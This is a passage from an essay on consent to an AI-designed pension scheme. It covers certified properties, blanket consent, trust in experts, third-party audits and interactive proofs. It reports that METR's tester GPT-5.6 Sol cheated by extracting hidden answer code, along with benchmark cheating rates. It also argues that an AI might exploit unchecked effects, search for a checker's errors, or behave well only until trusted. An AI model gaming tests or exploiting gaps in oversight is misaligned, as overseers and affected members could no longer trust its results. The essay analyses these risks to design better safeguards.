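| How strongly the AI favours the effect (*w*) | Chance that the chosen design has it |
|---|---|
| 1 (not at all) | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The members receive the same certificate in every row. All million designs satisfy the five properties, so learning that the chosen one does gives a member no reason to think it lacks the effect.

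An AI could favour the effect without aiming at it. Suppose it picks the cheapest design, and designs with the effect tend to cost less because neighbours who look in on old people save the scheme money. The costs of designs without the effect follow a bell curve, and the costs of designs with it follow the same curve moved down by one standard deviation. A lottery would still produce the effect 1% of the time, but the cheapest of the million designs would have it almost half the time, or about 99% of the time if the average saving were two standard deviations. Choosing the most extreme case magnifies modest differences in the average, so an AI that searches very widely for savings may be especially likely to find them in things nobody listed.

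The operator could ask for many certified designs and pick one at random. This would bring the risk back to 1% if the operator picked from all million designs, but it would help little if the AI supplied a shortlist of the thousand cheapest.

A certificate rules out every effect that contradicts a listed property. But a member has to judge the risk of any effect compatible with all five properties from what she knows about the designer, such as what it was trying to achieve and how it searched.

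### How AI systems treat the checks they face

Current AI systems give some reason to doubt that an AI's choices would be independent of what its checkers overlook. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

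The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts meant discarding data from some of the most informative tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR did not regard any of these values as reliable.

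In newer results, cheating rates vary widely between models. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, plants shortcuts such as ready-made answers in its tasks without expressly forbidding them. In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported that every model tested had tried to cheat in at least 48.2% of cases. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives figures that include a newer model and range from 11% to 78%. A tracker from the security company Gray Swan gives rates between 0.8% and 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Cheating is evidently not inevitable, and the results depend a good deal on the test.

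These are tests of particular tasks, and a valid proof is much harder to get around. If the 12% cap has been correctly proved, a contribution can't be 15%. But an AI that is rewarded for low costs can satisfy all five properties and still save money on whatever nobody checks.

### Agreeing to terms that one has not read

People already agree to many details they never see. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn wrote that a customer who signs a printed form specifically accepts the few terms she bargained over and the general type of transaction. She also gives what he called blanket assent to any unread terms that are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine the terms she bargained over.

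Hillman and Rachlinski (2002) defend blanket assent for internet contracts, provided that courts also apply two familiar doctrines, one that lets them refuse to enforce unconscionable terms and one that protects the customer's reasonable expectations. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) comes very close to a rule about deal-breakers. It excludes a term from the agreement if the firm has reason to believe that the customer would not have signed had she known the form contained it.

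In the pension scheme, blanket assent would cover the seven months of higher contributions but probably not the resettlement. That result is attractive, but Margaret Jane Radin, in *Boilerplate* (2013), denies that people consent to fine print at all. Omri Ben-Shahar's review, *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, summarises her position as being that fine print is mere paperwork and that customers have not given it even blanket assent. She objects particularly to terms that take away ordinary rights to legal redress. In later work with Robin Kar, she calls such text "pseudo-contract". Butler (2023), in *Boilerplate and contractual language*, considers that criticism alongside blanket assent and agrees that the problems are significant.

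Radin's objection also applies to everything the AI leaves off its list. The designer writes the unlisted part and the members never see it, so saying that they consented to it would favour the designer. This counts against using the list to excuse what lies outside it, but doesn't show that agreement to the list itself is worthless. A defender can accept the objection and still say that the members consented to the five properties, which are short and which they did read.

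Medical researchers use broad consent to keep a donor's blood or tissue for future studies that nobody has planned yet. It is a form of the generic consent that O'Neill accepted within limits. The American federal rules that permit it require a general description of the types of research, full enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. Unless researchers intend to tell the donor about particular studies, they must warn her when she consents that they won't, and that she might have refused some of them. An ethics board must also confirm that any study relying on her broad consent falls within it.

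People who give blood for research can object strongly to uses of it that do them no physical harm. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American people who live in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. Many of them believed it was for diabetes research, although the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the remaining samples. Even a complete list of physical risks would not have included the uses these donors objected to.

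Consent to printed contracts and tissue banks relies on somebody being able to read the details that the consenting person skips. A judge can read a disputed clause, and an ethics board can read a study's plan before the study begins. Neither could understand much of the AI's rules. A judge could still assess an effect once it became visible, but by then a third of the members might have moved.

### Three ways to improve the list

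One remedy is for people to write the list themselves before the AI designs anything, as the engineer writes the safety policy for her own machine. The AI would then have no say over what the list mentions. Surveys could help people decide what to include. Millum and Bromwich suggest finding out what volunteers want to know about medical studies, which may include things that researchers seldom tell them, such as the chance that a study will never finish. They add that what people need to hear depends on their culture. Where people believe that sorcerers use blood, for example, a doctor may need to explain exactly what will happen to a blood sample.

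People can list only the effects they can imagine, and it is hard to know which items are essential. Millum and Bromwich describe a study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who assembled a panel of experts on consent to biobanks, which store tissue for research. The experts reached a consensus on the facts a donor must understand. They then learned that a third of potential donors had failed to understand at least one of them, even after review and retesting. For several of the facts, over 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude donors who had not understood them.

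Independent parties, such as consumer groups, actuaries and rival AI systems, could add to the list by looking for effects the members had missed and demanding a proof or a counterexample for each. Several reviewers are better than one only if they overlook different things. If five reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an effect, all five will miss it about 17% of the time, but five copies of the same AI system might all miss it 70% of the time because they could overlook the same things.

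Now suppose that the reviewers detect and reject nine-tenths of the 10,000 designs that have the unwelcome effect. That leaves 1,000 such designs among 991,000, so a lottery would pick one about 0.1% of the time, down from 1%. But if the AI strongly favours the effect and can offer a new design after each rejection, it may well end up with one of the remaining 1,000. Outside review therefore helps most against accidental deal-breakers, even if the reviewers have every incentive to look hard.

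The most ambitious remedy is to add a catch-all property stating that the scheme does nothing you would object to if told. This would cover resettlement even if nobody had thought of it in advance. *Elusive Consent* (2021) proposes a similar test for sex, in which whether a person has disclosed enough depends on whether he has a justified belief that his partner would consent to the encounter given all its features. The pension operator could hardly form such a belief about a million members on its own. It would need a model of what they object to. The AI could at best prove that, according to this model, each member would still join after hearing about any of the scheme's effects, so the proof, like the solvency guarantee, would depend on the accuracy of its model.

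Anyone building such a model would have to decide how to describe each effect to people. A member might welcome the scheme if told that its bonuses "help older people live near their friends" and refuse it if told that they "pay older people to leave their homes", though both descriptions are true. She might also accept any one of twenty effects but not all twenty together. The model should predict whether she would refuse if told about an effect, not whether she would eventually be glad she had joined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will one day refuse treatments that reliable algorithms predict they would be glad of. On the usual view of informed consent, doctors would still have to respect those refusals.

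Even a very good model would be vulnerable to an AI that searched for its mistakes. If the model caught 99% of the 10,000 unwelcome designs, 100 would remain, and choosing designs at random would turn up one of them about once in 10,000 tries. An AI that kept trying designs until the model approved a very cheap one might pick one of those 100 most of the time.

One scheme also would not suit everybody. Suppose the scheme has 500 notable effects and each is a deal-breaker for one member in 10,000, independently of the others. Then about 49,000 of the million members would have at least one deal-breaker. An honest AI would have to tell these members that it could not certify the catch-all property for them, and they would know to ask more questions before joining.

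The catch-all might work better as a term of the agreement than as a proved property. The operator would agree that no member had consented to anything she would have refused if told about it, much as the *Restatement* excludes terms that a firm has reason to think its customer would reject. The operator would not need a model when she signed. If she later learned of the bonuses and said she would never have joined, the operator would have to show otherwise or accept that it had no permission to apply that part of the scheme to her. Some members would no doubt claim objections they had never had, and the term would do nothing about effects that nobody noticed.

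## How checking a property differs from trusting an expert or an auditor

The members of the pension scheme have to take on trust whatever the scheme's list of properties leaves out. People routinely trust those who know more than they do. A patient can validly consent to heart surgery without being able to explain how the heart-lung machine works or why the surgeon wants a vein from her leg. If she may reasonably rely on her surgeon, it isn't obvious why the members may not rely on an AI that knows more about pensions than any surgeon knows about hearts.

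The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson can rationally believe an expert as long as she has good reason to think that the expert has good reasons for his claim. This holds even if she has not investigated the question, could not do so competently, and may not understand the expert's evidence. Her reasons concern the expert, for instance that he has done the necessary research, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more. He also thinks that a layperson who always insists on making up her own mind will have cruder and less reliable opinions, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

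Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig describes a physics paper whose 99 authors measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted, and many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. But he insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain ends with the surgeon for a patient and with the AI for a pension member. Thousands of other surgeons could examine the surgeon's reasons, but no human being could examine the AI's reasons on the member's behalf. Hardwig's argument doesn't require the expert to be human, so she might still believe the AI rationally. She would need good reason to think that it had good reasons, though, and patients usually get that from other people who know the field.

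Hardwig is also concerned with what people should believe, whereas consent settles what others may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Plato's remark that a sick man must go to the physician, just as anyone who wants to be governed must go to someone able to govern. In modern medicine, however, a patient can refuse a treatment no matter how many physicians advise it. A Jehovah's Witness can believe everything his doctors tell him about a blood transfusion and still refuse it. Experts can tell a member what the scheme will probably do, but she still has to decide whether to let the operator run it.

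### What a novice can find out about an expert

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks that novices need not trust experts as blindly as Hardwig suggests. He imagines a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. She cannot settle the question herself, but she can look for evidence of five kinds:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including the replies to the other;
2. agreement from further experts;
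3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, wants citizens to judge whether scientists are expert, honest and responsive to criticism, and asks how much of this they could do with a high-school education and access to the web. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, up to the leaders of the field in question. Conflicts of interest, past fraud and cherry-picked data count against a scientist's honesty. Scientists are unresponsive to criticism if they avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it.

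Anderson illustrates the last failure with a man who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the man repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't answered. Anderson advises citizens who have identified the trustworthy experts to accept their consensus if they have one and to suspend judgement if they don't. On climate change, Anderson found that a few minutes with a search engine was enough. In one survey of the scientific literature, for instance, three-quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it.

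### The same evidence about a superintelligent designer

If only similar AI systems are competent to assess the pension scheme's design, a track record keeps more of its value than any other of Goldman's five kinds of evidence. Evidence about interests keeps some of its value, while agreement and credentials lose most of theirs. Arguments help only where they lead to something a person can check.

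#### Arguments

Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice can learn from an expert's argument. The novice may follow the argument and see that it is good, which is impossible here because she can't understand the design. Or she may notice that one expert answers every objection while a rival can't, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching.

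A superintelligent designer would probably win a debate with any human critic whether or not its scheme was good. Winning would only confirm that it knew more than the critic. It would also rarely make the mistake of Anderson's evolution denier. Failing these tests would show that a designer was untrustworthy, but a member would learn very little from seeing it pass.

A debate between rival AI systems could be more useful. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if she can't. "This design treats its members well" is esoteric. But a rival AI might claim that a woman of 61 who earns 2,100 a month and changes jobs twice in a year would pay 13% of her income. That claim is exoteric, because the operator can run her case through the rules and see whether it breaks the cap. This works even if the rival is dishonest or ill-intentioned. However,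 if the rival reports no such case, that is reassuring only if it was able and willing to find one.

#### Agreement

Anderson's citizen looks for a consensus, and an operator could easily produce one by asking a hundred AI systems. Goldman shows why that might be worth no more than asking one. Let *H* be the claim that the scheme has no unlisted effect its members would refuse to accept, and let *X* and *Y* be two assessors who both approve the scheme. The odds that *H* is true, after both reports, are the starting odds multiplied by two ratios:

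> P(*X* approves if *H* is true) / P(*X* approves if *H* is false)
>
> P(*Y* approves if *X* does and *H* is true) / P(*Y* approves if *X* does and *H* is false)

If *Y* is a follower who copies everything *X* says, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and *Y*'s approval adds no evidence beyond *X*'s. The ratio is also 1 if *Y* agrees with *X* 80% of the time whether or not *H* is true. Goldman calls such an assessor a non-discriminating reflector.

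Suppose that each AI assessor approves 90% of good schemes and 30% of bad ones, and that a member initially gives *H* a 50% chance. One approval raises her confidence to 75%. Five independent approvals would raise it to 99.6%, but five approvals from copies of the same system would leave it at 75%. If the assessors were similar but not identical, and each later one approved 90% of the good schemes and 75% of the bad ones among those that all the earlier assessors had approved, five approvals would raise her confidence to about 86%.

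Human experts share influences too, and Goldman thinks novices should expect this. But he says scientists may be partly independent if they reach a conclusion by separate experiments, or if they look for objections their colleagues missed. The operator could therefore gain some independence by using AI systems with different training and instructing each to attack the design, though a member would struggle to tell how different the systems really were.

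#### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods they regard as fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. Similarly, the top of Anderson's scale consists of scientists whose work other experts in the field use and reward. No human examiner has mastered the AI's methods, so an AI could get the highest credentials only from other AI systems.

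People can still test the AI on problems whose answers they can check. But this only establishes its ability in areas where such problems exist, and even there the results can be hard to interpret, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests. An excellent mark in actuarial science would be some evidence that the AI could design a good scheme, but only weak evidence that it had done so.

#### Interests

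Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can find out who sponsored a report without any medical training. Similarly, members of the pension scheme can find out who commissioned the design, how the operator makes money, and perhaps what the operator asked the AI to achieve.

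The AI's aims are harder to discover than a human expert's. A surgeon may want money, reputation or shorter hours, and patients know roughly how each might affect his advice. An AI's aims might be unlike these and might not match what its developer intended. Hardwig points out that scientists can worry less about one another's bias because they can test one another's arguments. For a layperson, he says, bias is one of the few good reasons not to defer. If no human can test the AI's arguments, every human is in the layperson's position. Evidence about the AI's aims would then matter a great deal, and most of it would come from its developer or from other AI systems.

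#### Track record

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, novices can tell that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. The same applies to a mechanic whose repairs work, especially since there are far more wrong ways to repair a car than right ones.

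This evidence is available even if no human understands the design, because members can see whether their pensions arrive, but it accumulates slowly. If an AI had designed 100 schemes, and each had run for thirty years without failing, the true rate of failure could still easily be as high as 3%. Supporting the 99.9% in property (5) from experience alone would take about 3,000 thirty-year schemes with no failures, even assuming that a bad decade would not make many of them fail at once.

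Also, a good record mainly shows that an expert can get things right. Observing the sun and moon doesn't change how they move, but an AI might design excellent schemes while people were still deciding whether to rely on it, and worse ones afterwards. Its record would also leave out effects that nobody had thought to measure, such as how many members moved house. Most observers would probably have counted earlier schemes as successes if they had paid every pension on time, even if they had also resettled people.

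### When a favourable review might excuse ignorance

The closest existing argument that certification can stand in for understanding comes from medical research. Patients who join clinical trials often confuse the aims of research with the aims of their own care, a mistake researchers call the therapeutic misconception. They may therefore fail to understand how a trial's risks compare with its benefits. If valid consent requires that understanding, much valuable research is unethical.

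Gopal Sreenivasan (2007) argues in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* that valid consent doesn't require comprehension, developing a case he first made in 2003. He thinks the usual view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard and makes researchers wholly responsible for participants' comprehension. In his view, researchers must disclose the facts and may hope that participants understand them, but a participant's consent can be valid even if she does not.

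Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs the part of his 2003 argument that matters most here:

1. Understanding a trial's risks and benefits gives participants a chance to protect their interests.
2. In some trials, an independent committee has established that the benefits to the participant outweigh the risks to her, without counting any benefit to science or to future patients.
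3. Joining such a trial is therefore in her clinical interests whether or not she understands the balance.

Sreenivasan argues that a capable adult who has received the relevant information and freely agrees to join a clinical trial gives valid consent, even if she has misunderstood the risks and benefits. The claim is restricted to trials that comply with the regulations and have passed the first phase of human testing.

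Bromwich replies that no trial both meets Sreenivasan's conditions and has the problem Sreenivasan wants to solve. Trials that compare two standard treatments nearly always add risk, even when doctors sincerely disagree about which is better and a participant's own doctor might have prescribed either. The added risk comes from the extra blood samples, scans or biopsies that researchers need, which do nothing for the patient. A few studies need only the results of ordinary care and may meet Sreenivasan's conditions, but participants in them who think their treatment is directed at their own good are right, so they have no misconception to excuse. Bromwich adds that extending the argument to all low-risk trials would not rescue it, because it relied on participants' clinical interests already being safe.

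These objections depend largely on facts about medical trials. A trial exists to produce knowledge, mostly for other people, so it imposes burdens that its participants would not otherwise have. A pension scheme doesn't have to impose burdens for that purpose. An independent panel might truthfully certify that joining was a good bet for every member, counting only her own contributions and payments. Members would not know how the scheme worked, but they wouldn't need to hold any false belief about whom it was for. Sreenivasan's argument may therefore suit some pension schemes better than medicine.

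Relying on a panel still has a weakness, because the panel must know what the members' interests are. Sreenivasan's committee looks after clinical interests, and a pension panel would presumably look after financial ones, so it could honestly approve the scheme that pays a third of its members to move house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doctors' training scarcely prepares them to know their patients' distinctive non-medical interests, and nothing suggests that actuaries know more about members' marriages and friendships.

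Sreenivasan also suggests that, after a favourable review, we should treat an ignorant decision to join a trial the same as an ignorant decision to stay out. People may refuse without understanding, so perhaps they may also accept without understanding. Bromwich denies that the two are alike. A person who ignorantly refuses an operation may miss a benefit, but nobody wrongs her by leaving her alone. If she ignorantly agrees, the surgeon cuts into her body, which violates her rights unless she has given real permission, and that requires some understanding of what she is permitting.

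Consent needn't require much understanding. Bromwich observes that she can sell someone her laptop without knowing what he will do with it, and she and Millum later developed a minimal account of the understanding that consent requires. So with a favourable review, a member might not need to understand how likely the scheme is to fail, but she would still need to understand that the operator will take up to 12% of her income.

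### What made auditors tell the truth in Gujarat

An auditor is an expert paid to examine what the report's readers cannot see for themselves. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up an audit system for heavily polluting plants. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed suitable degrees and fresh certification every two years, and they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could bar them for false reports, but the plants chose and paid them.

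Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. By lottery, 233 plants came under new rules and 240 stayed with the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
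- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. This was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work, while plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

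The old fee was suspiciously low, because a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. When the colleges repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report compliance, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved and not just which auditors took part. The plants responded by polluting less, and the dirtiest reduced their pollution most.

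Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

A citizen who had checked only the Gujarat auditors' credentials would have found the right degrees and valid certificates. Goldman's advice to look at interests would have served her much better, because it would have led her to ask about the auditors' interests. The same advice applies if AI systems audit an AI's designs. Suppose ten AI auditors are available, and each would wrongly pass a bad design 20% of the time, independently of the others. If the operator can try all ten and publish the most favourable report,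 a bad design has an 89% chance of passing. If someone else picks one auditor at random, the chance is 20%.

But the Gujarat reform worked on auditors who could already measure the pollution correctly, and it relied on colleges that could repeat a reading at the same place and compare the numbers. The operator of the pension scheme could arrange similar checks on contributions and payments, but not on the design if the only available checkers shared the first auditor's blind spots.

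### Auditing AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of the safety practices of companies that build the most capable AI systems (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, 2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue.

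The audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the public will see redacted summaries, while the full reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum civil penalty of $3 million per violation.

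Developers will hire these auditors themselves, much as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The auditors may still report honestly, since state officials will read the full reports and a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect. But Gujarat's auditors also had a reason to be honest, because they reported to a regulator that could end their careers.

Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that a coalition of startups and small AI companies also objected that the audits are expensive. It quotes Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who regards auditing as a basic safeguard and not "the upper limit of accountability."

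A representative of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told lawmakers that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without national standards or certification, according to CBS News. The bill's House sponsor answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, and later amendments clarified what an audit should include. Auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit and a standard method for measuring pollution, so a second team could show that the first was wrong. When two auditors can disagree about whether a company's precautions are adequate without either being mistaken, a repeat check is much less likely to expose a dishonest auditor.

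These audits won't cover the pension schemes or treaties an AI might design. But a prospective member could learn something from them about how carefully the developer had tested the AI, which is useful evidence of the kind Goldman and Anderson recommend.

### Checking the claim instead of the person who makes it

Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who announces a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether we should believe him depends partly on whether he is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child. But if he also hands over a formal proof and a reliable checker accepts it, it no longer matters who he is. The proof would be just as good if it came from an AI with terrible intentions.

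The main difference between checking a property and trusting an expert is that a member who relies on testimony has reasons that are about the expert, as Hardwig says, while a valid proof is a reason to believe the claim itself, given the proof's assumptions. The member may still not understand the proof, and with some kinds of proof even the checker need not read the whole argument.

The member still has to trust someone. She probably can't inspect the checking program, so she believes that it works because programmers tell her so. Hardwig would recognise this as ordinary reliance on experts, but the experts she ultimately relies on are now people rather than the AI. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages long, short enough for many programmers to read and look for mistakes. Checkers do have defects, but she can run the same proof through several written by different teams and consider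 how each has performed on thousands of earlier proofs. Most of Goldman's tests therefore work well for judging the people who write proof checkers, even if they work badly for judging the AI that designs the scheme.

One large advantage of trusting a good expert is that it gives people some protection against harms they never thought to list. A surgeon who finds an unexpected tumour can consider what her patient would want, even without instructions for that case. Similarly, if the pension AI were both wise and well-disposed towards the members, it might have dropped the resettlement bonuses because people would hate them. A proof that contributions stay under 12% gives no protection against unlisted harms. Proofs are most valuable to members who doubt the designer, but those members also have the most reason to worry about what the proofs leave out.

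| | What one must trust | What a layperson can check | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | The expert's ability and honesty, including on matters nobody listed | The expert's record and visible interests, and perhaps whether independent experts agree | Other experts object, or things go wrong later |
| Audit | The auditor's ability and independence, and the choice of what to measure | Who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone repeated the measurements | A repeat measurement disagrees, if someone is able to make one |
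| Proof-checking | The checker, the starting assumptions, and the match between the formal statement and the promise | Whether several independent checkers accept the proof | A sound checker rejects a bad proof at once, but a wrong assumption or badly stated promise may go unnoticed until it does harm |

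## Being convinced by an interactive proof

Necula and Lee's kernel checked a finished proof step by step. In an interactive proof, the prover makes a claim and then answers questions from a verifier that usually has far less computing power. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare for them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai published a closely related version the same year.

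An interactive proof must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small stated probability. Soundness has to hold even against provers who lie, adapt their answers and know far more than the verifier, which makes interactive proofs attractive to people deciding whether to believe a superintelligent designer.

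### A colour-blind verifier

A man who can't tell red from green has two balls that look the same to him. A woman with normal sight tells him that one is red and the other green, but he suspects she is bluffing. He shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows her a ball again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can always tell, but if they are the same, she has to guess and will be right half the time.

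A bluffing prover therefore passes all 20 rounds with probability 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. The man now has excellent grounds for believing a claim about colours he can't see, without having to trust the woman.

A bluff would have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, but the chance that she is bluffing also depends on what he believed beforehand. If he initially put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against her, 20 correct answers multiply her odds by about a million, to roughly 1,000 to 1 in her favour. If he were more suspicious, he could ask for more rounds.

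The figure also depends on his tossing a coin to decide whether to swap. People who try to act randomly tend to fall into patterns, and if the woman could predict 90% of his choices, she would have about a 12% chance of bluffing through 20 rounds. An AI might be very good at such predictions, so a human verifier should choose by tossing a coin or rolling a die.

### Finding one fault among a thousand requirements

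Each round has an even chance of exposing a lie about the balls, but most lies about a pension scheme would be harder to catch. Suppose the scheme has to meet 1,000 requirements and breaks exactly one. Checking one requirement at random finds the fault with probability 1/1,000. After *n* independent checks, the chance of having found it is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which reaches 95% only at about 3,000 checks. It would be better to check every requirement once, which takes 1,000 checks and is certain to find the fault.

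If the scheme broke 50 of the requirements, 59 random checks would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Random checking is good at detecting widespread faults but bad at detecting a single fault, which is presumably all a dishonest designer would need.

Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by rewriting the proof so that a single fault shows up almost everywhere. Suppose the prover writes 0 for each requirement the scheme meets and a non-zero number for each one it breaks. The prover finds a polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through these thousand values, and tabulates its value at a million places. (The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime just over a million, which keeps the numbers small.) If the scheme meets every requirement, the polynomial is zero everywhere. If it breaks even one, the polynomial can be zero at no more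 than 999 places, so a verifier who looks up one place at random will see a non-zero number about 99.9% of the time.

A dishonest prover could fill the table with zeros, so the verifier also has to test that the table comes from a polynomial of low degree and that the polynomial matches the scheme. Most of the ingenuity goes into designing those tests so that they also take little work. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved that any statement with a conventional proof of reasonable length can be checked this way. The verifier reads a fixed number of symbols, however long the original proof was, and catches a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the test makes the remaining risk as small as the verifier wants. The prover must fix the whole table before the verifier chooses where to look, because a prover who supplied entries on request could make up each one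 to fit the tests.

### Claims that have no known short proof

Property (5) of the pension scheme is that it stays solvent for 30 years with probability at least 99.9% under a stated model. Suppose the model makes each of the 360 months good or bad with equal probability. The property then means that at most 0.1% of the 2^360 possible sequences of months bankrupt the scheme. There are too many sequences to list, and mathematicians know of no general way to write a short conventional proof about such a count, but an interactive proof can establish the bound.

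A two-month example shows how. A good month is 0 and a bad month is 1, and the scheme fails only if both months, *x* and *y*, are bad. The product *xy* is 1 for that sequence and 0 for the other three, so the true number of failing sequences is 1, but the AI claims it is 0. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks the AI to add up the cases for *y* and give the count as a formula in *x*. The true formula is just *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the AI has to send a different straight line whose values add up to 0, such as 5 − 10*x*.
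2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and substitutes it for *x*. The AI's line gives 9, while the true one gives 40. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the AI had at most one chance in 101 that they would agree.
3. The AI now has to defend the false claim that the total for *x* = 40 is 9. It sends a line in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The verifier picks another random number, say 17, works out 40 × 17 himself, and compares the result with the AI's line.

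The lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. A much larger prime makes that probability negligible, and a scheme with 360 months needs only 360 rounds.

Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check in a reasonable time by questioning a powerful enough prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

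However, the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI will have. To answer honestly about 360 months, the prover may have to add up all 2^360 sequences unless it finds a shortcut. Much recent research is therefore on "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does far less.

### When the verifier is a person

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose the colour-blind man misremembers whether he swapped the balls in 1% of the rounds. A bluffer gains nothing from this, because she is still guessing, but an honest woman now passes all 20 rounds only 82% of the time.

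*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what can still be guaranteed when a fallible person questions a large language model. In its main example, a model proposes a conference schedule that it claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement for a conflict-free schedule. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails, or if she runs out of rounds.

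Each passed check adds to the evidence. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. The evidence starts at 1, and each pass divides it by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that she is prepared to run. For a risk of 5%, she needs the evidence to reach 20. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

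> P(she accepts a false claim) ≤ δ
>
> P(she accepts a true claim) ≥ (*a*₁*c*₁)(*a*₂*c*₂) … (*a*ₖ*c*ₖ)

Here *a* is the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately in a given round, and *k* is the number of rounds she needs. The bound on false claims holds whatever strategy the model uses, and neither bound requires the rounds to be independent.

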